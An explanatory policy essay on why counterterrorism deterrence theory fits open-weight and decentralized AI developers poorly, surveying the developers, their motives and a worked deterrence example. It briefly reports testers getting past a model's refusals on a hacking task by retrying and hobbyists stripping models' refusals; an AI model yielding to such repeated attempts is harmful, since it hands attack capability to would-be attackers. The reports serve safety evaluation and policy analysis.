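# Why counterterrorism deterrence theory fits open-source and decentralized AI developers poorly

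## What did theorists conclude about deterring terrorists after 2001?

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect worse consequences if they do, while offering a better outcome if they refrain. Much of the theory developed around states with nuclear weapons, which had capitals, armies and populations that a rival could threaten. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scholars and officials in the United States had to ask how much of it applied to terrorist networks, which hold no territory and some of whose members are willing to die.

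A similar question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Some firms, institutes and individuals publish open-weight models, which anyone can run by downloading the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) and using them with the model's code. Others pursue decentralized training, in which many parties contribute computers and no central organization is in control. A government that thought some of this work dangerous would face scattered people and groups with no common headquarters, so it might naturally look to counterterrorism theory for help. The comparison is structural and implies no moral judgment, since most open developers act lawfully and many work under their own names. It also fits poorly, and explaining where requires describing the theory first.

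### Deterrence, denial and compellence

A rental deposit deters tenants from wrecking the kitchen because they lose the money if they do and get it back if they don't. If the landlord kept every deposit regardless, deposits would give tenants no reason to be careful.

In *Deterring Terrorism*, the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva (2005) define a deterrence strategy as one that combines a threat or action that makes an adversary expect to lose more by acting with an offer, spoken or implied, of a different outcome if the adversary holds back. They add that the deterrer itself must impose the losses in at least some circumstances, because otherwise the strategy is only persuasion.

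Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm something an actor values if it acts, as a speeding fine does. The threat can also apply to conduct that comes before the harmful act. A fine for holding a phone at the wheel punishes something that tends to come before a crash. Trager and Zagorcheva likewise hold that a state can threaten to retaliate for the preparations that lead to an attack.

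Deterrence by denial discourages people from attempting an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a heavy bicycle lock can deter a thief from trying to steal the bike. States use this approach when they fortify embassies, reinforce cockpit doors, or show that they will not make concessions to terrorists. Defense differs because it only limits the damage once deterrence has failed.

Compellence is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo what they have already begun, as when a neighbor threatens to call the police unless a party gets quieter. *The Global War on Terrorism*, an article in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, gives the example of the 1986 American air strikes on Libya, which were partly meant to make Colonel Qaddafi stop sponsoring attacks on American targets in Europe. Trager and Zagorcheva think much of what holds for punishment also holds for compellence.

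### Why terrorists looked undeterrable

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration said that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists, pointing to soldiers who seek martyrdom and an enemy "whose most potent protection is statelessness" (text reproduced by the Acronym Institute). Trager and Zagorcheva sort the doubts of that period into three objections. The first is that terrorists are irrational and do not weigh costs against benefits, so threats cannot influence them. The second is that terrorists may be rational but care about their cause so much more than about life, liberty or property that no punishment could outweigh it. The political scientist Robert Pape described suicide attackers in these terms. The third is that even a terrorist who feared punishment might have no "return address", political scientist Richard Betts's phrase for an identifiable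 person, organization or place against which a state can carry out its threat.

### Six conditions for a threat to work

Before they answer the objections, Trager and Zagorcheva set out what has to be true for deterrence to succeed. Their requirements come to six:

1. The actor understands the threat, whether it is explicit or implied.
2. Costs and benefits influence the actor's decisions enough to matter.
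3. The state can hold at risk something the actor values.
4. The actor values that thing more than what it expects to gain by acting.
5. The threat is credible.
6. The promise to hold back if the actor complies is credible.

Punishment depends on conditions 1 to 6, but denial depends only on conditions 1 and 2, so it can work on people whom a state has never identified.

A threat is credible only if the state has both the capability and the incentive to carry it out. Carrying it out must not leave the state worse off than letting the provocation pass. Trager and Zagorcheva judge this over the long run, so a state may accept a loss now to deter others later.

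Condition 6, that the target must trust the promise of restraint, is the easiest to forget. Trager and Zagorcheva use a Cold War example to show that extra nuclear weapons, which seemed at worst useless, could weaken deterrence. A state with a larger arsenal may have more to gain from striking first, so its rival has less reason to trust its promise of restraint and may strike first itself. In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a study from the research organization RAND, Davis and Jenkins (2002) doubted that terrorists could be offered a credible promise of this kind. The United States was trying to eradicate terrorist organizations and they knew it, and a group that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

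Together, the conditions describe a bargain. There must be some outcome that both sides prefer to each doing its worst to the other, so their preferences must overlap somewhere. The overlap can be small, as when bitter enemies both want to keep a war limited. But if their preferences are exactly opposed, deterrence is impossible, because anything one side could offer would by definition be a loss to itself, which it would refuse to accept.

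The bargaining view also implies that a concession helps deterrence only if the state can later withdraw it. Releasing captured militants may reduce a grievance, but it gives the state little leverage over what the group does next, because members who do not fear capture will not fear recapture. Staying out of a group's local conflict is a better concession because the state can always intervene later.

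### How Trager and Zagorcheva answered the doubts

Theorists found the objection that terrorists are irrational the easiest to answer. Terrorist groups, if not all their members, usually rank their goals and pick methods that serve them. Pape himself argues that groups adopted suicide attacks because the tactic had extracted concessions from democracies. Other scholars have disputed his methods, but the reply does not rest on his work alone. Deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence the group somewhat (condition 2), not that the group calculate perfectly.

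They regard motivation as the most serious difficulty, and they come at it from two directions. One is to look for people and moments where motivation is weaker. A bomber seconds from his target is about the worst possible candidate for deterrence, yet critics had taken him as the typical case. Behind him stand others, such as financiers, who may be less committed, and behind the attack lie months or years of preparation. At any stage, Trager and Zagorcheva argue, a participant will stop when the risk of detection and punishment outweighs the benefit of a successful attack multiplied by its probability of success. In symbols, with *q* for the chance of detection and punishment, *C* for what the punishment would cost him, *p* for the chance that the attack succeeds and *B* for what success is worth to him, he stops when

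*qC* > *pB*.

Early in a plot, the probability of success, *p*, is small. Suppose success is worth 100 to a conspirator. On the eve of a well-prepared attack, with *p* at 0.8, the punishment he expects has to exceed 80 to stop him. During recruitment, with *p* at 0.1, it only has to exceed 10. Theorists therefore advise states to threaten retaliation for early steps, because a milder or less certain punishment can deter them, even though these steps are often the hardest to detect.

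Their other approach is to threaten the militants' political goals. A militant who is willing to die for a goal may be very unwilling to see it set back. Many groups with global rhetoric care most about a local struggle, and a powerful state can often choose whether to influence the outcome of that struggle. Their main test case is a separatist group in the southern Philippines, but they also discuss Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. In 1996 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon heavily but did not stop Hezbollah's rockets. American diplomats then brokered an agreement under which Hezbollah would not attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its local allies would not attack Lebanese civilians. Fighting in southern Lebanon continued within limits. Trager and Zagorcheva judged the agreement generally successful up to the time they wrote. Israel and Hezbollah went to war in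 the summer of 2006, only months after the article appeared, so the example is better evidence that such bargains are possible than that they last.

They concede that neither threats nor offers will deter terrorists who are extremely committed and whose goals are the exact opposite of the state's. When such a group goes quiet, it may only be preparing a larger strike. For the United States, they put only certain parts of the al-Qaida network in this category. Claims that deterrence has worked are hard to check, because people deterred by a threat look much like people who never meant to act. They acknowledge this problem, and chose the Philippine group partly because its past cooperation with al-Qaida showed what it might otherwise have done.

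These theorists answer the objection that terrorists have no return address by noting that they are often easier to find than the phrase suggests. Al-Qaida had known bases in Afghanistan before 2001, and states that spend enough on the search have found members of more dispersed groups as well. A state also doesn't need to find every terrorist, just as the prospect of arrest keeps many people from stealing even though the police don't catch every thief. When terrorists are too committed to be deterred by the risk of being caught, the state can still make their political goal harder to reach by sending aid to the government they are fighting, pressing other governments not to give in, or supporting the group's rivals. None of these measures requires finding the terrorists.

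That last argument is the most important because it turns strong motivation from an obstacle into a source of leverage. It applies only if the group wants something political that a state can move out of its reach. Trager and Zagorcheva advise states to match their demands to the threats they can carry out, and they think threats of force are most useful when force could seriously disrupt a group but not destroy it.

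### From deterring a group to influencing a system

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked Davis and Jenkins for a framework for deterring terrorists. In particular, it wanted to know what members of al-Qaida valued and how the United States could put those things at risk. Davis and Jenkins found the concept of deterrence too narrow to organize the work, even after stretching its definition, so they broadened the subject to influence.

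They also stopped treating a terrorist group as a single actor. They describe al-Qaida as a system of many different actors, from leaders to the communities that shelter them, which cannot simply be turned off. Osama bin Laden may have felt that he had nothing to lose, but a wealthy backer with a family, a reputation and a comfortable life has a lot to lose. They therefore recommend asking under what circumstances a given effort might influence a particular person to do or refrain from doing a particular thing, instead of asking whether a state can deter al-Qaida.

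Even committed terrorists seem open to some deterrence. Davis and Jenkins point to a record of groups avoiding operational risk, and a recruit who would accept death in a spectacular success may balk at dying in a mission that fails. An imperfect defense can therefore deter attacks if its gaps are unpredictable. A barrier that fails at random, even fairly often, leaves every attacker unsure whether his attempt will get through, whereas a barrier with one door always open might deter nobody.

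Davis and Jenkins arrange the available kinds of influence as a ladder. On the bottom rung, a state co-opts someone by bringing him into a group so that he has a stake in how it fares. On the next three, it offers him something he wants, persuades him by argument or an appeal to his values, and dissuades him by showing that his plan is unwise. It makes a threat only on the fifth rung. Above that, it raises the risks and disruption that an operation faces, then uses denial, which means defeating attacks. On the top three rungs, it punishes, defeats or crushes an opponent now to deter the next one. Davis and Jenkins warn against climbing the ladder step by step because they consider escalation a Cold War idea that suits terrorism badly. They prefer a portfolio in which a state coerces some people and offers inducements to others at the same time.

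They called deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism, and they did not promise that adding inducements to threats would be enough. They noted that Israel had long been strong, determined and relentless, and had arguably also tried to uphold moral values and offer the Palestinians inducements, yet its deterrence had not succeeded.

Trager and Zagorcheva quote that verdict as an example of the view they oppose, but the disagreement is partly about what the word "deterrence" means. Both pairs of theorists expect some members of a terrorist network to respond to threats, and neither expects much from threatening the most committed leaders. By Trager and Zagorcheva's definition, the four lowest rungs are not deterrence when a state uses them alone, because doing so does not make terrorists worse off. The definition matters in practice when a state has no threats left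 to make. If it thinks only about deterrence, it may conclude that it can do nothing, when it could still try to influence terrorists with offers and arguments.

Later theorists added deterrence by delegitimization, or weakening the moral, religious or social justification that an actor and its supporters rely on. For instance, when a cleric condemns suicide bombing, recruits who respect him have more reason not to take part, even though no state has threatened anyone.

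### What the theory assumes about its targets

The arguments of both pairs of theorists imply five assumptions about the people they hoped to deter, though neither pair lists them. Any of these assumptions might fail for people who publish AI models or train them together over a network.

Because terrorists hide, much of the argument is about how to find them or how to deter them without finding them. Their acts are unlawful, so a state that threatens them has to consider whether it can reach them and whether it will follow through, but hardly whether the acts deserve punishment. They pursue goals that the state rejects, or at least can frustrate without giving up much of its own. They do harm through discrete attacks, each of which has to be prepared separately, so every attack they abandon prevents some harm. They also depend on a network of people who must keep working, so the next attack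 becomes harder to mount if the financier stops paying or the bomb-maker quits.

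## Who are the open and decentralized AI developers, and can a state find them?

Unlike terrorists, the companies behind the most capable open AI models don't hide. They put their names on their models, and anyone can look up where they operate and often who invests in them. Some people who modify and upload models do hide behind usernames. But a government that wanted to restrain the leading developers would already know who they are, whereas Trager and Zagorcheva tried to solve the problem of deterring terrorists who are hard to find.

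### Why a state might want to restrain them

Governments worry more about what other people might do with open developers' models than about what the developers intend. Someone who wants to attack a bank's network or make a pathogen may lack the skill, and a capable model could supply it. In the Brookings Institution essay *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan treats biological weapons as especially worrying because a model without guardrails could guide a non-expert through finding the materials and making the biological agent.

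A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for harmful requests, block them and ban the users who send them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights. They can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

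Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and limit it if it favors attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI favors attackers in biology, where a new pathogen can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure, and in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave software unpatched for years. They conclude that publishing the weights of a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower's spies, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make bioweapons.

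### Whom "Superintelligence Strategy" would threaten

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose a system of deterrence, but they aim its threats at rival states rather than at people who publish such weights.

A government racing to build an AI far smarter than people might come to dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either outcome would endanger every other state. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage before either happens, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival might start by spying on the project, then secretly spoil its training runs, then openly hack its data centers, and in the extreme case bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is believable because such a project needs data centers that satellites can easily spot and that would be extremely costly to bury.

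Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project is arguably closest to what counterterrorism theory calls deterrence by denial, since a state that expects sabotage has less hope of success and so less reason to try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that rivals would act before the project succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat may give a state little reason to stop, because it would lose roughly as much by giving up the project as it would to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the state toward less risky methods and make it spend heavily on protection.

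Hendrycks and colleagues consider terrorist groups and small pariah states less predictable, so they would limit what these actors can do instead of trying to change what they want. States would track advanced chips, help companies guard their weights, and encourage them to build safeguards into the models they offer the public. For open models, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

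Most open developers are neither rival governments bidding for dominance nor terrorist groups that need to be kept from getting chips. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, is an American nonprofit that publishes models. An agreement on virology models would reach it only through a law that the US government passed and enforced. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to threatening developers when they propose presuming a developer partly responsible if someone uses its AI to cause serious harm. They hope this liability would motivate developers to keep improving their safeguards, but a developer can't update copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

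### The case for openness

AISI warns about the risks of open models but also lists their benefits. An organization can run an open model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work, and keep using it indefinitely. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it from customers. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* recounts that when Anthropic retired two of its Claude models, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working. Open weights also let outsiders examine a model directly, and some of AISI's own safety research depends on them.

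Competition from open models may have made AI much cheaper. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens (small pieces of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall, though it advocates for them and so is not neutral.

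Another argument is that if a handful of companies own every capable model, they decide who may use one and for what. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, describe the hope that cheap, collectively owned models could keep individuals and countries from losing economic and political influence. They add that people who would never give private data to a large AI company might let a model train on it if the data stayed on their own machines.

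Open models can help defenders too. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, the main site where people publish models. Hugging Face tried closed models first, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' rule, whether to restrict a model depends on which of them is right, and one successful defense isn't enough to show that.

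Evidence of the wider economic benefits is mostly indirect. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they acknowledge that few studies examine open-weight AI itself. They had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by July 2025, though they caution against treating that as evidence of safety.

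### What an open release contains

The main part of an open release is the weights. A big model's weights can fill several hundred gigabytes, and those of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla describes a setup for running Kimi K3 with 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Adapting a model can take far less hardware, and with the right technique, one person with a single high-end graphics chip can retrain some models for a special task in hours.

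Most developers withhold their training data and training code. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in its September 2026 report, and none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative requires for an AI system to count as open source. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate name for most of them. The Allen Institute shares more, publishing the data, training code and evaluation methods for its OLMo models along with the weights.

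Developers usually attach a license as well. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with few restrictions, while Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen model. Such limits are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people in China put Meta's open models to military use even though the license prohibited it. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright covers weights. But even if a license can't be enforced, a company that grants one in its own name has publicly identified itself.

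### Five kinds of developer

Firms build nearly all of the strongest open models, and most of those firms are Chinese. The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. In September 2026 RedMonk found only a few models from outside China among the largest and most capable, such as Nemotron from Nvidia and Inkling from the American startup Thinking Machines. Mistral, in France, is also known for open-weight models. Meta's Llama was the most prominent open family until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but Meta later turned to a closed model, Muse Spark. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025 after years of keeping its main models closed.

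These firms generally earn their money from something other than the weights. Nvidia hopes open models will sell more of its chips, IBM sells consulting and software around its own models, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their cloud services. Startups rely on investors. DeepSeek reportedly raised more than $7 billion in one round and Moonshot about $2 billion, according to the Blaze Media opinion piece *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). @IT reports that the Chinese government also backs Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion.

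The law varies with the firm's location. When Özcan and colleagues surveyed it in July 2025, China's rules on generative AI covered open and closed models alike but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The European Union had its AI Act, and Mistral had reportedly committed to a voluntary code meant to help developers comply with it. The United States had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models. By August 2026 the White House had a voluntary scheme for reviewing some closed models for cyber risk, but The Next Web reported that it left out open ones.

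Research institutes and nonprofits also publish models, including the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Tsinghua University, also in Beijing, shares credit with Z.ai for the open model GLM-4.6. Donations, grants and public budgets pay for much of this work. Özcan and colleagues describe no separate AI rules for such bodies, and a state can find them as easily as it can find a firm. But their models tend to be weaker. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025, rated all the new American open models, including the Allen Institute's, below the best Chinese ones.

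People who modify published models are a much looser group. Some compress a model so it runs on cheaper hardware, while others retrain it for a new task or remove its refusals. Blaze Media describes hobbyists who do this for reputation and pleasure. Companies do it too. The American startup Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training an existing model. Modifiers can live anywhere, and Hugging Face lets them publish under a username. The original developer's license may bind them, but the developer has to find them to enforce it.

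Prime Intellect and other startups are trying to decentralize training. Kryś and colleagues distinguish this from distributed training because people often confuse the two in policy discussions. In distributed training, one organization spreads the work across several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, no single organization is in charge. Nobody had fully achieved that by mid-2025, but Prime Intellect came closer with INTELLECT-1, which it trained on computers that various contributors ran on different continents. Both approaches rely on methods that let distant chips exchange data less often. A government can hold the company behind a distributed training run responsible, but a fully decentralized run might have no such company.

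For now the startups are easy to find. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the most prominent had together raised about $145 million by mid-2025, including about $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect. Investors put that money into companies with directors and bank accounts, even when the founders hope to create a network that nobody controls. Prime Intellect is based in San Francisco and Gensyn in London, so each is subject to local company law, though the people who contribute computers may live in many other countries.

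A few developers release models anonymously. In June 2026 a "stealth model" called Owl Alpha was among the five models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Mozilla counted it as open-weight. Users couldn't tell from the name who had made it, but OpenRouter presumably knew who was supplying the service.

Leaks can be harder to trace. In March 2023 an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that employees who believe strongly in free access might leak more dangerous weights. Anonymous releasers can't easily attract investors or sell services, so they usually need someone else to have paid for the training. The law still applies to them, but prosecutors have to identify them before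 bringing charges.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A government worried about dangerous capabilities would care most about the open developers closest to the frontier, meaning the most capable models that exist. Researchers often measure an open model's distance from the frontier as a lag, which is the time between its release and the release of an earlier closed model that performed about as well.

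These comparisons use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of general ability into one index. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also tested them in simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka keeps a running comparison based on an older, fixed version of a general index, so that changes to the index don't distort the result. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes his figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its newer estimate for cyber skills alone.

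| Estimate | Date | Ability compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | General | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

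The estimates don't show the gap between open and closed models steadily closing. AISI measured a longer lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. One of the shortest lags is in Raschka's comparison, where Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days earlier.

Public tests may also understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis that compared public tests with private ones. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest closed models on cyber tasks (UK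 AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Hobbyists are further behind than the table suggests, because they can't easily run the biggest open models. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top score. Kryś and colleagues found in mid-2025 that models from decentralized projects also did worse on tests than others of similar size, though the projects had mostly set out to prove that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues think governments may not need to intervene if such projects stay well behind and defenders use the time to prepare.

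### The return address reverses

The open developers nearest the frontier are mostly organizations that release models under their own names. Epoch's data names the organization and country behind open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These developers probably identify themselves because training a leading model takes a great deal of money, and investors and cloud customers want to know whom they are paying. Unlike terrorist cells, which must hide to survive, they would struggle to sell anything if they concealed who they were. The return-address problem is therefore reversed for them, because a state can identify them before it decides whether to threaten them.

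People who modify and upload models under pseudonyms can still be hard to identify. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, but that figure doesn't separate company accounts from pseudonyms or show how many uploaders a state could identify. A government with authority over the site could demand an account's records, which would sometimes lead to a real person but might at other times lead only to a throwaway email address.

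Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same Brookings collection, notes that even individual developers often work where state regulation and non-state use meet. Someone who removes a model's refusals may only want an assistant that helps write crime novels without moralizing, but a would-be attacker can download the same modified model.

Modifiers depend on people whom a state can find, because a hobbyist who can't afford to train a frontier model has to wait for someone else to publish one. Counterterrorism theorists similarly advised states to look for the financier behind the bomber. But a financier has to keep paying, whereas modifiers already have what they need once a firm has published its weights.

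### Finding a developer is different from having power over one

American officials know where to find Moonshot. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the company is based in Beijing. American regulators have no direct authority there, and an American court order may have little effect.

Washington could instead try the measures it raised in July 2026. Less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were improperly training their models on the outputs of American ones, and raised the possibility of sanctions and of banning American companies from using Chinese models. A ban would directly restrict American users and affect Moonshot only through lost business. Many American companies objected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restricting open models,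 and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week, @IT reports.

States have sometimes used force against terrorists abroad, as the United States did in Afghanistan. Force against a lawful company in Beijing would be an attack on China, and the United States would have to take China's response into account. "Superintelligence Strategy" discusses attacking AI projects in other countries, but only when a project threatens other states' security, and it favors sparing data centers that only serve ordinary users. If Moonshot ever became part of such a project, the United States would really be trying to deter the Chinese government.

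A government has the most power over developers at home. The European Union can regulate Mistral, and the United States can regulate the Allen Institute. Most of the leading open developers are in China, so the Chinese government, which also helps fund their work, is best placed to restrain them. Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on common safety guidelines for releasing models, so that malicious users can't pick whichever country has looser rules. The United States would then rely on China to restrain Moonshot, much as it once relied on other governments to act against militants in their territory.

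## What do these developers value that a state could threaten?

A government that has authority over a developer still has to threaten something the developer values. Fines, prison and the loss of a career frighten most people, but counterterrorism theorists had to plan for people who would accept all of these for their cause. Few open developers seem that committed, so a threat that would do little to deter a bomber might deter them. The same threat might also stop research the government never meant to discourage.

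### The motivation grid

Trager and Zagorcheva sort terrorists on a two-by-two grid, though both axes are matters of degree. One axis is motivation, which they define as how much terrorists value their political goals compared with other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. The other is how far the state could accommodate some of those goals.

| | The state could meet some of their goals | Their goals are the opposite of the state's |
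|---|---|---|
| Weaker motivation | Threaten their liberty, property or standing | Threaten their liberty, property or standing |
| Stronger motivation | Threaten their political goals | Expect a temporary pause at best |

A separatist who isn't afraid of prison might still call off an attack that would bring a powerful country into the conflict against him, unless he and that country wanted exactly opposite things. Trager and Zagorcheva think deterrence by denial can help in all four cases they consider, because terrorists gain less from attacking targets that a state has protected well.

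Davis and Jenkins divide terrorists into two groups by what they want. The first group wants the fight itself or acts from an absolute religious commitment, and changes its objectives as necessary to keep going. Davis and Jenkins think a state usually has to eradicate, deflect or isolate these people. The second group has practical political aims and will stop once it achieves them. A state still has to suppress this group, but it also has to deal with some of its grievances or others will take its place. Davis and Jenkins put al-Qaida's leaders in the first group and many of the people around them in the second.

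Terrorists who love the fight may also be the hardest to stop, but someone who writes code purely for fun can still give up a project as soon as it becomes unpleasant.

### What people get out of open source

Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why thousands of skilled programmers would work unpaid on software that big companies then use for free. They didn't think altruism could explain much of it. Some programmers wanted to fix a problem they had themselves, but many could also expect to gain a better job or the respect of other programmers later. Lerner and Tirole call these two rewards together the "signaling incentive". It is stronger when more people can see the work and tell who did it, as they can in open source, where anyone can read the code and projects credit their contributors. Many people who worked on Apache, a program that runs websites,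 went on to jobs at companies such as IBM. But Lerner and Tirole looked closely at only three projects, so their account is more a plausible explanation than a test.

According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), 56% of 1,196 contributors said that open-source work had been important in getting their current job. About as many thought it had raised their pay or improved their prospects. Three-quarters had full-time jobs, and just over half had an employer who paid them specifically to write open-source software. Yet their top three reasons for contributing were wanting a feature or a fix, enjoyment of learning, and enjoyment of creative work, none of which concerns money. A state can therefore still threaten the salaries of some developers who don't work on open source for the money.

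Those surveys cover software in general. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people from 14 open language-model projects. They gave similar reasons, along with some more specific to AI. Several wanted models that worked well in Thai, Polish or African languages. Others wanted to reproduce the results of closed models, or to keep the benefits of AI from going to a single company or country.

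A state can't use all of these motives as leverage. When Trager and Zagorcheva list social standing among the things a terrorist might fear losing, they exclude standing that comes directly from terrorism, since he would lose that by stopping anyway. Much of a developer's recognition likewise comes from releasing models. A state gains little by threatening that recognition, because the developer would also lose it by complying. It has to threaten something the developer would keep by not releasing a model, such as a job or a research grant. It could also offer recognition for other work, such as prizes for safety research.

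### Four developers on the grid

Trager and Zagorcheva weren't writing about software developers, so it takes some inference to decide where on their grid each kind belongs.

A publicly traded company is the easiest developer to classify. It answers to investors and generally releases open models to win customers, sell hardware or attract staff. According to *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), most of ten leading developers had released both open and closed models, so a company that gave up an open release could usually stay in business. The state could threaten it with fines or the loss of public contracts or market access. Because the company releases the model mostly for money, the state could estimate how large a fine would outweigh the benefit. The state could also accommodate the company by letting it sell access to the same model from the company's own servers. The company therefore belongs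 in the category of less motivated actors whose goals the state can partly meet.

A university group has more public-spirited reasons for releasing its work. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, a researcher at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, says it is good to give something back after training a model on 800,000 hours of publicly funded chip time. An interviewee at the National Library of Norway says its staff release whatever they "are allowed to release" because the government pays them. Such researchers would probably respect a limit on what they could publish.

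Academic groups also depend on the state for computers. A French public supercomputer trained the open model BLOOM, and a Polish supercomputing center trained Bielik. A government could make computing time conditional on following release rules without threatening to prosecute anyone. It could also give academics much of what they want by letting them publish their methods and share weights with approved laboratories. This wouldn't satisfy everyone, because researchers outside those laboratories couldn't fully check the results. Still, most university groups probably belong in the same category as the listed company.

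A hobbyist who modifies models may come closest to Davis and Jenkins's terrorist who loves the action itself, but only in that he enjoys the activity for its own sake. He may enjoy removing a model's refusals about as much as making it write better poetry, so if a website threatened to close his account, he might switch to the poetry. A hobbyist like this has weak political motivation, and the state can easily accommodate his wish to tinker. If he uses a pseudonym, he may be hard to find and therefore difficult to punish, but that isn't evidence of commitment.

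The committed advocate, who believes that nobody should be able to control AI, might belong in one of the boxes for stronger motivation, but his belief alone doesn't put him there. Trager and Zagorcheva measure motivation by what someone would give up for a cause. Richard Stallman, whom Lerner and Tirole quote, used the law to pursue his strong belief that it was unethical to forbid people to share or change software. In the early 1980s, AT&T began enforcing its claimed rights over Unix, an operating system that programmers had been sharing freely. Stallman started the Free Software Foundation, which introduced a license requiring users to keep its shared code open to others.

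The advocate's place on the other axis depends on what he wants. If he mainly fears that a few companies will control AI, a state could partly meet his goals by funding open research and leaving most open models alone. It could make that tolerance depend on restraint with the most dangerous ones. Trager and Zagorcheva similarly suggest that a state can sometimes deter large attacks by tolerating small ones. But if he wants AI that no government could stop, he wants what a worried government is trying to prevent. Of the two, only this advocate resembles the terrorists whom Trager and Zagorcheva consider undeterrable, and only if he would also accept severe punishment. None of the surveys measures how many such people there are.

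### A worked example

Trager and Zagorcheva apply the rule *qC* > *pB* to each stage of a terrorist plot, and it also works for a single release. A developer refrains when the expected punishment, *qC*, outweighs the expected benefit, *pB*, where *p* is the probability that the release achieves what the developer hoped for.

Suppose a government bans the release of a certain kind of model, and a salaried researcher and a committed advocate are each thinking of releasing one anyway. The numbers below are invented.

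| | Salaried researcher | Committed advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Benefit of success (*B*) | 10 | 400 |
| Expected benefit (*pB*) | 5 | 200 |
| Cost of punishment (*C*) | 200 | 100 |
| Chance of punishment (*q*) needed to deter | More than 2.5% | Not even 100% is enough |

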